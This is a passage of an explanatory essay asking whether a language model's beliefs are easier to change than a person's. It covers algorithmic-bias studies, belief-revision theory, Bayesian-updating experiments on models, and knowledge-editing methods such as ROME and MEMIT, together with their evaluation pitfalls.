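# Is changing a neural network's beliefs easier than changing a person's?

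## The claim, and what a fair comparison needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which its makers set by training it on a very large amount of writing. When asked for the capital of France, it will answer Paris. When asked about something that changed last month, or something that people often get wrong on the internet, it may well give a false answer in the same tone. The model's owner then has to find a way to change what it treats as true. Psychologists have long studied how to change people's false beliefs.

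Many people assume that a neural network's beliefs are easier to change than a person's, because the network's owner can rewrite its weights and nobody can do the same to a brain. They may be right, but a well-documented early example supporting this view comes from a machine very unlike a chatbot.

### Mullainathan's two studies

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) wrote that "changing algorithms is easier than changing people" in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a column for The New York Times. He was comparing two studies of racial discrimination he co-wrote. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of which carried a distinctively black name. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. This discrimination proved extremely difficult to fix, because an average across employers does not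 show which firm is at fault, and training against implicit bias seems to do little.

The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined commercial software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The software gives each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and those above the 55th are referred to their own doctor, who decides whether they qualify. Among some 50,000 patients of one large hospital, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8.

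The program's inputs did not include race. Its designers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs as a proxy for medical need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spends about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the program's cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed this bias, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

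To fix the algorithm, the researchers trained new predictors on the same records and changed only the quantity to predict. When they replaced total cost with the number of active chronic conditions, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias on 3.5 million patients, to build a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. Bias fell by 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and by 84% according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. According to the health-care foundation NIHCM, the researchers measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score.

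The hospital's records also allow a small comparison with human judgment. Doctors could correct the score when they decided whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who ended up in the programme were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. So the doctors corrected very little of the error. But nobody had told them about it or tried to change their minds, so this shows only that they did not fix it unprompted.

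I think most readers who see what the repair involved would agree that the case carries over to language models less than the column's headline suggests.

 

The researchers trained new programs instead of revising the old one. This was cheap because a risk score has a single output and a single target, which its designers can swap for another. The designers had mistakenly assumed that cost equals need, and once they gave up that idea, they could train software without it. A language model has no single target to swap. It answers any question in open text, and the numbers that produce a false answer about one subject also help produce true answers about thousands of others. Training a new model from scratch for every error would cost far too much, so its owner has to alter the existing one and hope that nothing else changes.

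### What a model's owner can reach

An example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) helps explain what "rewriting the numbers" involves. A model is given the unfinished sentence "New Orleans is in". It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers in sequence, where the model combines them with its own stored numbers, called weights. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

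Training makes such predictions better. The usual measure of error, the loss L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one a great deal. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the slope of the loss: how much L would rise if w rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

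new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, often with human ratings of the model's answers as a guide, and turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant.

A model's weights hold no record of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Using the model after training does not change the weights either, so anything new must arrive through the context window, the text the model can process at one time, such as the user's question, the conversation so far, or a news article from a search. That text can completely change the answer, but a new conversation starts from the same weights.

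The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based a general argument on this access in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They reasoned that if people could observe and modify everything in a human brain, optimisation algorithms could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce a desired behaviour. Nobody can do that, so parents and teachers rely on example, reward and punishment, which amounts to "poking and prodding at the human brain's learning algorithms from the outside". The owner of a neural network can run that calculation on the network. Pope later said in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024) that AI is "a lot easier to control than people are".

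Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, disagrees with much of Pope and Belrose's essay but accepts its facts about access. Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and run gradient descent on them, and no laboratory can do the same with a mouse's brain. He adds that seeing the weights falls far short of understanding them. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work.

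Byrnes's point only partly undoes the argument. A gradient step needs no understanding, because the owner specifies the wanted answer and the calculation gives a change that makes it more likely. But Byrnes's point applies to everything else. An owner who can't read the weights can't tell by inspection whether the model has adopted a new view of the world or only a new reply to one question, and has to test it to find out.

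### Can a model believe anything?

Asking whether a model's beliefs are easy to change assumes that it has some. For this comparison, it is enough to say that a model believes a statement if it has a stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if the statement were true. This definition assumes nothing about experience or understanding. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a weaker behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks it directly. A system that only repeats memorised answers might meet that weaker definition.

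One common objection is that a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Tracking the truth might likewise help a network predict text. They acknowledge that this shows only that a language model could have beliefs, and they propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with other such states, work the same way across subjects, and play a part in producing the model's output.

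Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this behaviourally by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and which condition of a social-science experiment produced the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, some for the probability of the event and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case by a single degree of belief, a hidden number between 0 and 1, requiring that the chance of acting on the event rise with that number.

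Such a scheme would fail on a system that improvised each answer separately. It worked well for the most capable models, where the inferred number correctly ordered pairs of unseen answers roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every figure and still refuse to call this "belief". But the predictive sense of the word is the one that matters for how hard beliefs are to change, because an owner who corrects a model wants its later answers and decisions to reflect the correction.

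It is also unclear who or what would hold the belief, because models readily play characters. One view, which *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) calls illusionism, is that these characters do not exist and so cannot believe anything. The paper responds that if we can predict and explain a character's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs, the character may be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "real pattern", and may have a mind on that basis.

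That reply won't satisfy everyone, and it doesn't settle whether a model that someone has "persuaded" is just acting. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) developed a way to check in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and looked at claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, for instance that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They recorded what the models said and also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. On their scale, a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1.

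Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 in-character answers per figure taught it to play the figures convincingly, but moved the old falsehoods up the scale by only 0.05. When the experimenters objected that many experts disagree, the model defended the falsehoods 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training moved the falsehoods by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. Both versions still had an instruction to play the character in their context window, so the instruction alone cannot explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text, but its results agree here with how the model responded to the objection. Researchers can distinguish, to a useful degree, between performance and deeper changes in what a model says.

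### Three routes into a model, two into a person

There are three ways to change what a model says. Its owner can edit the weights directly, with a calculated adjustment aimed at one fact. The owner can also retrain it, usually by fine-tuning it on new text. And anyone can talk to it, putting arguments and evidence into the context window.

Only the last of these has a counterpart between people, who otherwise change through experience, and even that counterpart is imperfect. Byrnes points out that a person who thinks about a hard question for ten minutes has a permanently different brain afterwards, while a language model does not edit its weights while it thinks. Giving a person a good argument is therefore both conversation and a little retraining, whereas a model loses the argument when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

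A model's belief, in the ordinary sense, depends partly on its weights and partly on the text before it. Changing the text doesn't change the weights, so it matters which of the two has changed. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then give a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which train of reasoning the model happened to produce before answering.

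Resetting also makes models unusually good experimental subjects. A researcher can test fifty arguments on the same model, starting from the same state every time, whereas each argument a person hears slightly changes how they respond to the next.

Neural networks also have a real advantage of scale. A company that changes a model's weights and deploys them changes every copy that runs on them, however many users it has. People have no shared file, so a campaign that broadcasts one message to a whole country must still persuade each listener, and it will fail with some. But whether a million copies are easier to change than a million people can have a different answer from whether one model is easier to change than one person. Mullainathan compared one program with a labour market full of hiring managers, and the program would be easier to change than the whole market even if it were harder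 to change than any single manager. Copying also spreads mistakes just as efficiently, and users who cannot change the weights do not have this advantage.

### Six yardsticks

A fair comparison needs to apply the same tests to neural networks and people. Many of these tests come from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, in which Hase, Diab and colleagues changed a model's answer to one question, then checked paraphrases of the question, statements that follow from the new answer, neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, and random unrelated facts. Another is the challenge test from Sturgeon and colleagues. The remaining measures are how long the change lasts and how many resources it takes.

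| Yardstick | What it asks | Test on a model | Test on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Does the reply to the plain question change? | Ask it in several wordings | Ask, or request a rating of the statement |
| Resistance to challenge | Does the new belief survive an objection? | Object, or ask whether it is sure | Present a counter-argument |
| Consequences | Do other beliefs that depend on it change too? | Pose problems whose answers rest on the new claim | Look at later inferences and choices |
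| Persistence | Does the change last? | Test in a new conversation and after further training | Test again after weeks or months |
| Collateral damage | What else has changed that should not have? | Check nearby facts, random facts and general skill | Check related true beliefs and trust in good sources |
| Cost | What did the change take? | Count computing, text and labour, per model and per copy | Count time and money, per person changed |

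The health-care repair does well on the measures that apply to it. The scores changed, and the work was cheap enough for the researchers to offer it to health systems for free. The side effects were modest. The patients ranked highest by the illness predictor accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the cost predictor. But a risk score can't respond to arguments or draw conclusions, so Mullainathan's example provides no evidence on challenge and consequences, the measures on which a language model most resembles a person.

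## What a rational change of belief would require

Beliefs support one another, so anyone who changes one usually has to change others too. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) pictured everything a person believes, from local geography to the laws of logic, as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. An observation that conflicts with these beliefs forces some change, but it doesn't determine which. In one of his examples, a person believes there are brick houses on Elm Street. If she walks down the street and finds none, she will normally drop that belief and a few related ones, but she could keep it by deciding that she is hallucinating.

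In Quine's view, people can hold on to any statement if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, and they can revise any statement, even a law of logic. In practice, they tend to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. They can easily give up a belief about some houses, but giving up a law of physics would mean rethinking a great deal. Philosophers call this picture the web of belief.

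### Revision as logic

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a more exact theory in 1985, known by their initials as AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a believer as a set of sentences, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. K can change in three ways:

- Expansion (K + p) adds a sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
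- Contraction (K ÷ p) removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision (K * p) adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. The believer first gives up the opposite of p and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

The difficult step is contraction, as an example in *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) shows. Suppose you believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. You infer that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then you learn that it is in Brazil. You have to give up at least one of your three original beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

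Under AGM, believers should give up as little as possible, a principle called minimal change. They should first give up their least entrenched beliefs, which are those with the least value for explanation and further inquiry. A law of nature is normally more entrenched than a single fact. If you had seen both men's birth certificates but had only heard a rumour that they were compatriots, you would stop believing the rumour.

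### Revision by degrees

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, but people usually hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence. Bayesian theories represent that confidence as a probability, or credence, and use Bayes' rule to update it when evidence arrives.

Suppose that Rui is 95% sure that his old colleague Ana lives in Lisbon and 5% sure that she lives in Porto. He then gets a message from her that mentions crossing the Douro on her way home. Such a message is 20 times likelier if she lives in Porto: say a 20% chance if she lives there and 1% if she lives in Lisbon. Imagine 10,000 situations that fit what Rui knew beforehand. Ana lives in Lisbon in 9,500 of them and sends the message in 95. She lives in Porto in the other 500 and sends it in 100. Rui has received the message, so only these 195 situations remain possible, and Ana lives in Porto in 100 of them, or about 51%. The same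 calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence = (5 ÷ 95) × 20 = 20 ÷ 19

Rui also thought there was a 0.6 probability that Ana took the Lisbon metro to work if she lived in Lisbon, and no chance that she did otherwise. Before the message, his credence that she used it was 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Now it must be about 0.49 × 0.6, or 0.29, provided that he learns nothing else about her commute from the message. If he becomes more confident that Ana lives in Porto but still expects to meet her on the Lisbon metro as often as before, his change of belief is incomplete.

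The example also shows that resistance can be rational. Rui received strong evidence for Porto but ended up almost undecided, because he started out with good reason to think otherwise. If the message had been only five times likelier from Porto, he should still have been 79% sure of Lisbon. A stranger who began at 50–50 and followed the same rule as Rui would be 95% sure of Porto after reading the original message.

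One argument for making credences, or degrees of belief, follow the rules of probability is that someone whose credences break them can accept bets that are guaranteed to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the case of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. She should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the statement is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. But avoiding Dutch books doesn't determine which credences to start with, and Bayesians still disagree about which ones are reasonable.

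Neither theory can show how hard revision is in practice. AGM assumes that the believer is a perfect logician and accepts the new sentence, although later variants allow the believer to reject it or to protect certain core beliefs. According to Almeida and Casals, exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so it can't be used for large collections of beliefs, and the theory offers little guidance on where the order of entrenchment should come from. Bayes' rule gives the credence that Rui should reach, but not how much effort he will need to reach it. Only experiments can show how far people fall short of these standards, usually by changing their beliefs too little, and how far neural networks do.

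### What goes wrong when an owner edits a fact

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applied these standards to knowledge editing, which directly adjusts a model's weights to change one fact. The paper listed 12 open problems, which fall into three groups.

Some problems concern what a good edit would be. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, and there is no accepted theory for deciding which is right. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believed, as it did for Rui and the stranger. And a typical edit contains only a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or evidence, whereas a person who heard this would ask who said so. Owners want a model to accept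 their corrections and doubt false claims from strangers, but nothing in the edit shows whether it is a correction or a false claim.

Other problems concern testing. If biologists report that a new species is a vertebrate, experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a model should think it is that the animal is venomous, so an answer key is hard to write. Most tests also measure how well an edit replaces a truth with a falsehood, although model owners mainly want the reverse. Earlier research found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than introducing new ones.

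The remaining problems concern whether models have beliefs that an owner can edit. Models readily play characters, so it may be unclear whether an edit changes the model's belief or a character's. Even a model with beliefs of its own can express confidence in two ways, through the probability it gives to an answer or by writing "I am 80% sure". An edit may change only one of these.

Hase and colleagues addressed the lack of known correct answers by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right response. They took names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and added dependencies between them, so that where someone studied made some occupations more likely than others. They then generated 204 million tokens of text containing 100,000 true facts, and trained a small language model of 83 million parameters on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90%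 of the facts. A separate Bayesian program, fitted to the same text, calculated what a rational believer should conclude after each of 5,000 edits.

One edit changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. In this invented world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned her new university but did not infer her new occupation. The results below cover all the edits that, like this one, should have changed the answer to a dependent question. The error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and those of the Bayesian program.

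| Question | Correct before edit | Correct after edit | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited kind of fact, about another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

These edits changed the direct answers perfectly and did almost no damage to facts about other subjects, but they almost completely failed to carry over to the consequences of the new facts. The failure was not limited to probabilities. After learning the sentence about the new university, the model still did not accept that this sentence "is true".

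The experiment tested only one editing method, on a model that was tiny by current standards and had apparently never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. The researchers say a larger model might do better, which has to be checked by testing these ripple effects on full-sized models. But the right answers were known in this experiment, so uncertainty about them can't explain the model's failures.

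### Training keeps no list of reasons

Some early AI programs were designed to handle this problem. The truth maintenance systems that Jon Doyle developed in the 1970s recorded the reasons for each belief, so that when a reason no longer held, the program could find all the beliefs that depended on it.

Next-word training doesn't record which beliefs are reasons for others. Suppose a model's training text includes both "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana takes the metro to work". No label in the text marks one as the reason for the other, and the training loss is equally low whether the model stores two separate facts or infers the second from the first. The network may still learn some dependencies because they help it predict text, but there is no list of them that the owner or a gradient step could use.

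An owner who tests a model only on what it currently believes can't tell which of its beliefs depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answers about the party and about Smith.

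Hase and colleagues add that a model gets no practice at revising its beliefs during training. The text it learns from and the human ratings used to fine-tune it are fixed, so it never has to take in new information and adjust its other beliefs to fit. An edit is a little more next-word training, and there is no obvious reason why that should trigger a skill that next-word training did not teach. They do mention one piece of contrary evidence, which is that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, and this is part of what a rational believer would do.

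### Models against Bayes' rule

More recent tests mostly put the evidence in the context window without changing the weights. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used short texts in which, for example, a speaker prefers reading "social observers" and then names either Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a favourite author. They used the model's own probabilities to calculate how far the evidence should shift the odds between the two, and compared this with the actual shift. The correlation rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest model to 0.74 for the best. But the odds shifted too little in every model, typically by 30% to 48% of the correct amount on a logarithmic scale. All the models were pretrained without any fine-tuning and had at most about 15 billion parameters.

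*AutoDiscovery* (2025) found the opposite error. After a model that was confident in a hypothesis read 25 statements for it and 25 against, its credence fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. A Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning models to follow instructions teaches them to rely heavily on whatever text is in the prompt. If so, the two results are compatible, since Imran and colleagues tested models without that training.

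Models also respond to things that should make no difference. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 294 people on a puzzle about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Both people and models came close to the Bayesian answer when told that one of the two had performed surgery, but the order of the questions affected the models more than the people. When Claude first estimated how often doctors and nurses operate, it was 100% certain in all 210 trials. When that question came last, its typical answer was 95%.

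A subtler test is whether a believer's current confidence matches the confidence he expects to have later. If Rui expects tomorrow's evidence to make him, on average, less sure of Lisbon, he should already be less sure today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that in 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues found language models violating it.

Training can remove some of these faults. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend one of three flights after seeing which ones a traveller chose earlier. The original model did little better than chance at matching an ideal Bayesian's recommendations. A model fine-tuned on the traveller's true choices matched them 69% of the time, and one fine-tuned on the Bayesian's own recommendations,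 including its wrong guesses, matched them 84% of the time. The researchers used probes to read the traveller's likely preferences from the better model's middle layers. Copying these estimates into the other model improved its choices, though not to the same level. Bayesian training therefore changed more than the final answer, at least in this narrow task.

The largest improvement came from letting models reason before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and gave models the starting probabilities, the exact reliability of each experiment and the results so far. Models that had to answer at once ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. When the researchers let newer models write out their reasoning first, the answers were almost exactly right. In a harder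 version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but, with no way to run one, made up the output. With access to a programming tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

So a good current model can do Rui's calculation when someone sets it out, but it is much less reliable at keeping its credences consistent across conversations. When Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were open to a Dutch book in almost every test. Within a single conversation, where the model could check new answers against earlier ones in the context window, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for a smaller model, Gemma 4. An edit to the weights has to work without that help, in conversations where nobody mentions the changed fact.

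## Experiments that rewrite single facts in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model by adjusting its weights directly. An edit with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later methods build on, takes about two seconds.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward module then processes the numbers at each token separately. To find out which parts matter, the researchers ran sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the model three times, a procedure they call causal tracing:

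1. In the first run, they let the model answer normally ("Seattle") and saved all its internal activations.
2. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward modules contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

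This is an average, and some facts don't fit it. For "Windows Media Player", the model relied on the first word of the name instead of the last. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later reported "surprising differences" between the results of this kind of tracing and the effects of editing.

### Writing a new answer into a layer

ROME treats part of a feed-forward module as a memory. A grid of weights, W, turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which holds what the model recalls about it:

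Wk = v

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs the subject's key. It runs a number of short texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the activations at the last token. It then uses gradient descent to search for a new value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. Up to this point no weight has changed. The last step calculates a new grid, W′, that turns the key k\* into v\*:

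W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where L = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

L is the new value minus the old one, divided by a number chosen so that the edited weights produce exactly the new value. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying the column L by that row gives a grid of changes to add to W. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, based on 100,000 samples from Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change along directions that many other keys use.

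A very small memory shows what this does. Suppose a firm has one manager in each city, Ana in Lisbon and Tomás in Porto, and Ana has a deputy in Lisbon called Marta. Ana then takes over Tomás's job. Each key and value in the memory has two numbers. In a value, a larger first number means Lisbon and a larger second number means Porto. W and C are both the identity, the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so at the start every key returns itself.

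Ana's key is k\* = (1, 0) and her new value is v\* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the divisor is 1. The grid of changes therefore has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Person | Key | Output before | Output after | What is now true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | (1, 0): Lisbon | (0, 1): Porto | Porto |
| Marta | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6): Lisbon | (0, 1.4): Porto | Lisbon |
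| Tomás | (0, 1) | (0, 1): Porto | (0, 1): Porto | No longer manager in Porto |

The edit works perfectly for Ana. It also unintentionally moves Marta to Porto, only because her key resembles Ana's. Tomás stays where he was because his key has nothing in common with Ana's, even though this leaves Porto with two managers. The calculation spreads the change to similar keys, whether or not the facts stored under those keys depend on the edited one.

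Real keys are much longer (16,384 numbers in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters), so there is more room to keep subjects apart, but the same problem appears. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In the artificial world that Hase and colleagues built, editing a fact almost never updated the facts that depended on it.

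### From one edit to thousands

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and it changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), can insert thousands of facts together. It collects the keys of all the edits in a matrix K and their new values in a matrix M, spreads the change over several layers, and calculates for each layer:

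change to W = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

ROME forces the new value exactly, whereas this formula balances the new facts against the old ones. In the small memory it would move Ana only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because C there gives the old keys as much weight as hers. MEMIT therefore imposes new facts a little less strongly but disturbs earlier ones less. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when GPT-J was edited repeatedly, ROME lost almost three times as many of the earlier edits as MEMIT did, though recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened under both.

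*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects existing knowledge more strictly. It takes a sample of keys for knowledge that should stay the same and allows only changes that have no effect on them. It also keeps the keys of its own earlier edits, so that later edits disturb them less. But protecting some keys can shift the damage to unprotected ones. In the small memory, protecting Marta's key while still moving Ana all the way gives a W′ with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33). Marta stays at (0.8, 0.6), but Tomás now comes out as (1.33, −0.33), which means Lisbon. He did have to give up his post in Porto, but the change was a side effect of the formula, which would have done the same to any other fact stored under that key.

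### Near-perfect scores and how researchers got them

These methods do very well on the usual tests. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true answer with a false one, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old. Their method, ROME, succeeded 100% of the time on the original wording and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, which should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the original wording, but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

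Editing a fact also changed what the model wrote freely. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that fits the edit but is made up. It still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. Meng and colleagues warn that even successful edits lead models to guess plausible new facts that are probably false.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether an owner could use such methods to correct real mistakes. They took 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, found the ones each model got wrong, and edited in the right answers. Then they asked the questions again as people usually do when testing chatbots, with an instruction first, and had another language model grade the complete answer. Averaged over several methods and models, edits succeeded about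 96% of the time on the customary test of editing methods and 39% on this more realistic one. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last two columns come from a sample of 1,000 questions for which the researchers edited in the answers one after another.

| Method | One edit, customary test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
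|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the edit) | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE (adds a separate memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

For single edits, the average of the six methods in the realistic test was 38.5%.

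The standard test gives such high scores partly because it helps the model. For example, one edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. When researchers test this edit, they supply "Horacio" before the model has to predict "Coppola", so a mistake in the first word can't spoil the rest. This technique is called teacher forcing. Researchers also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, give credit for partly correct answers, and ask the question in exactly the form that the edit used. The model doesn't get this help in normal use, because nobody has the right answer in advance.

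Cutting answers short hid many of the errors. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, finish its answers to the bare questions, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and that of simple fine-tuning fell from 100% to 20.2%. Some of the models kept repeating their answer, as one did with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Others went on to add something false, for example that April Fools' Day "ends at noon on April 2nd".

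The realistic score is a little harsh as a measure of belief, since a model that keeps repeating the right name has arguably changed its answer. But an owner needs a model that stops after giving the right answer, and most methods did too badly after 1,000 edits to justify a more favorable interpretation. Average success after 1,000 edits was about 9% across all methods and three models. Simple fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but it ruined most unrelated answers. GRACE left unrelated answers alone but taught the models almost nothing.

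The usual measures can miss this kind of collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the five edited models fell to random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while their measured edit success stayed at 100%.

### Does the model accept what it now answers?

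A person who has really learned that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English will not answer "English" when asked which language was not her mother tongue. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked edited versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, negated questions like this one. They used nine editing methods and four sets of facts, making 2,000 edits for each set in batches of 100.

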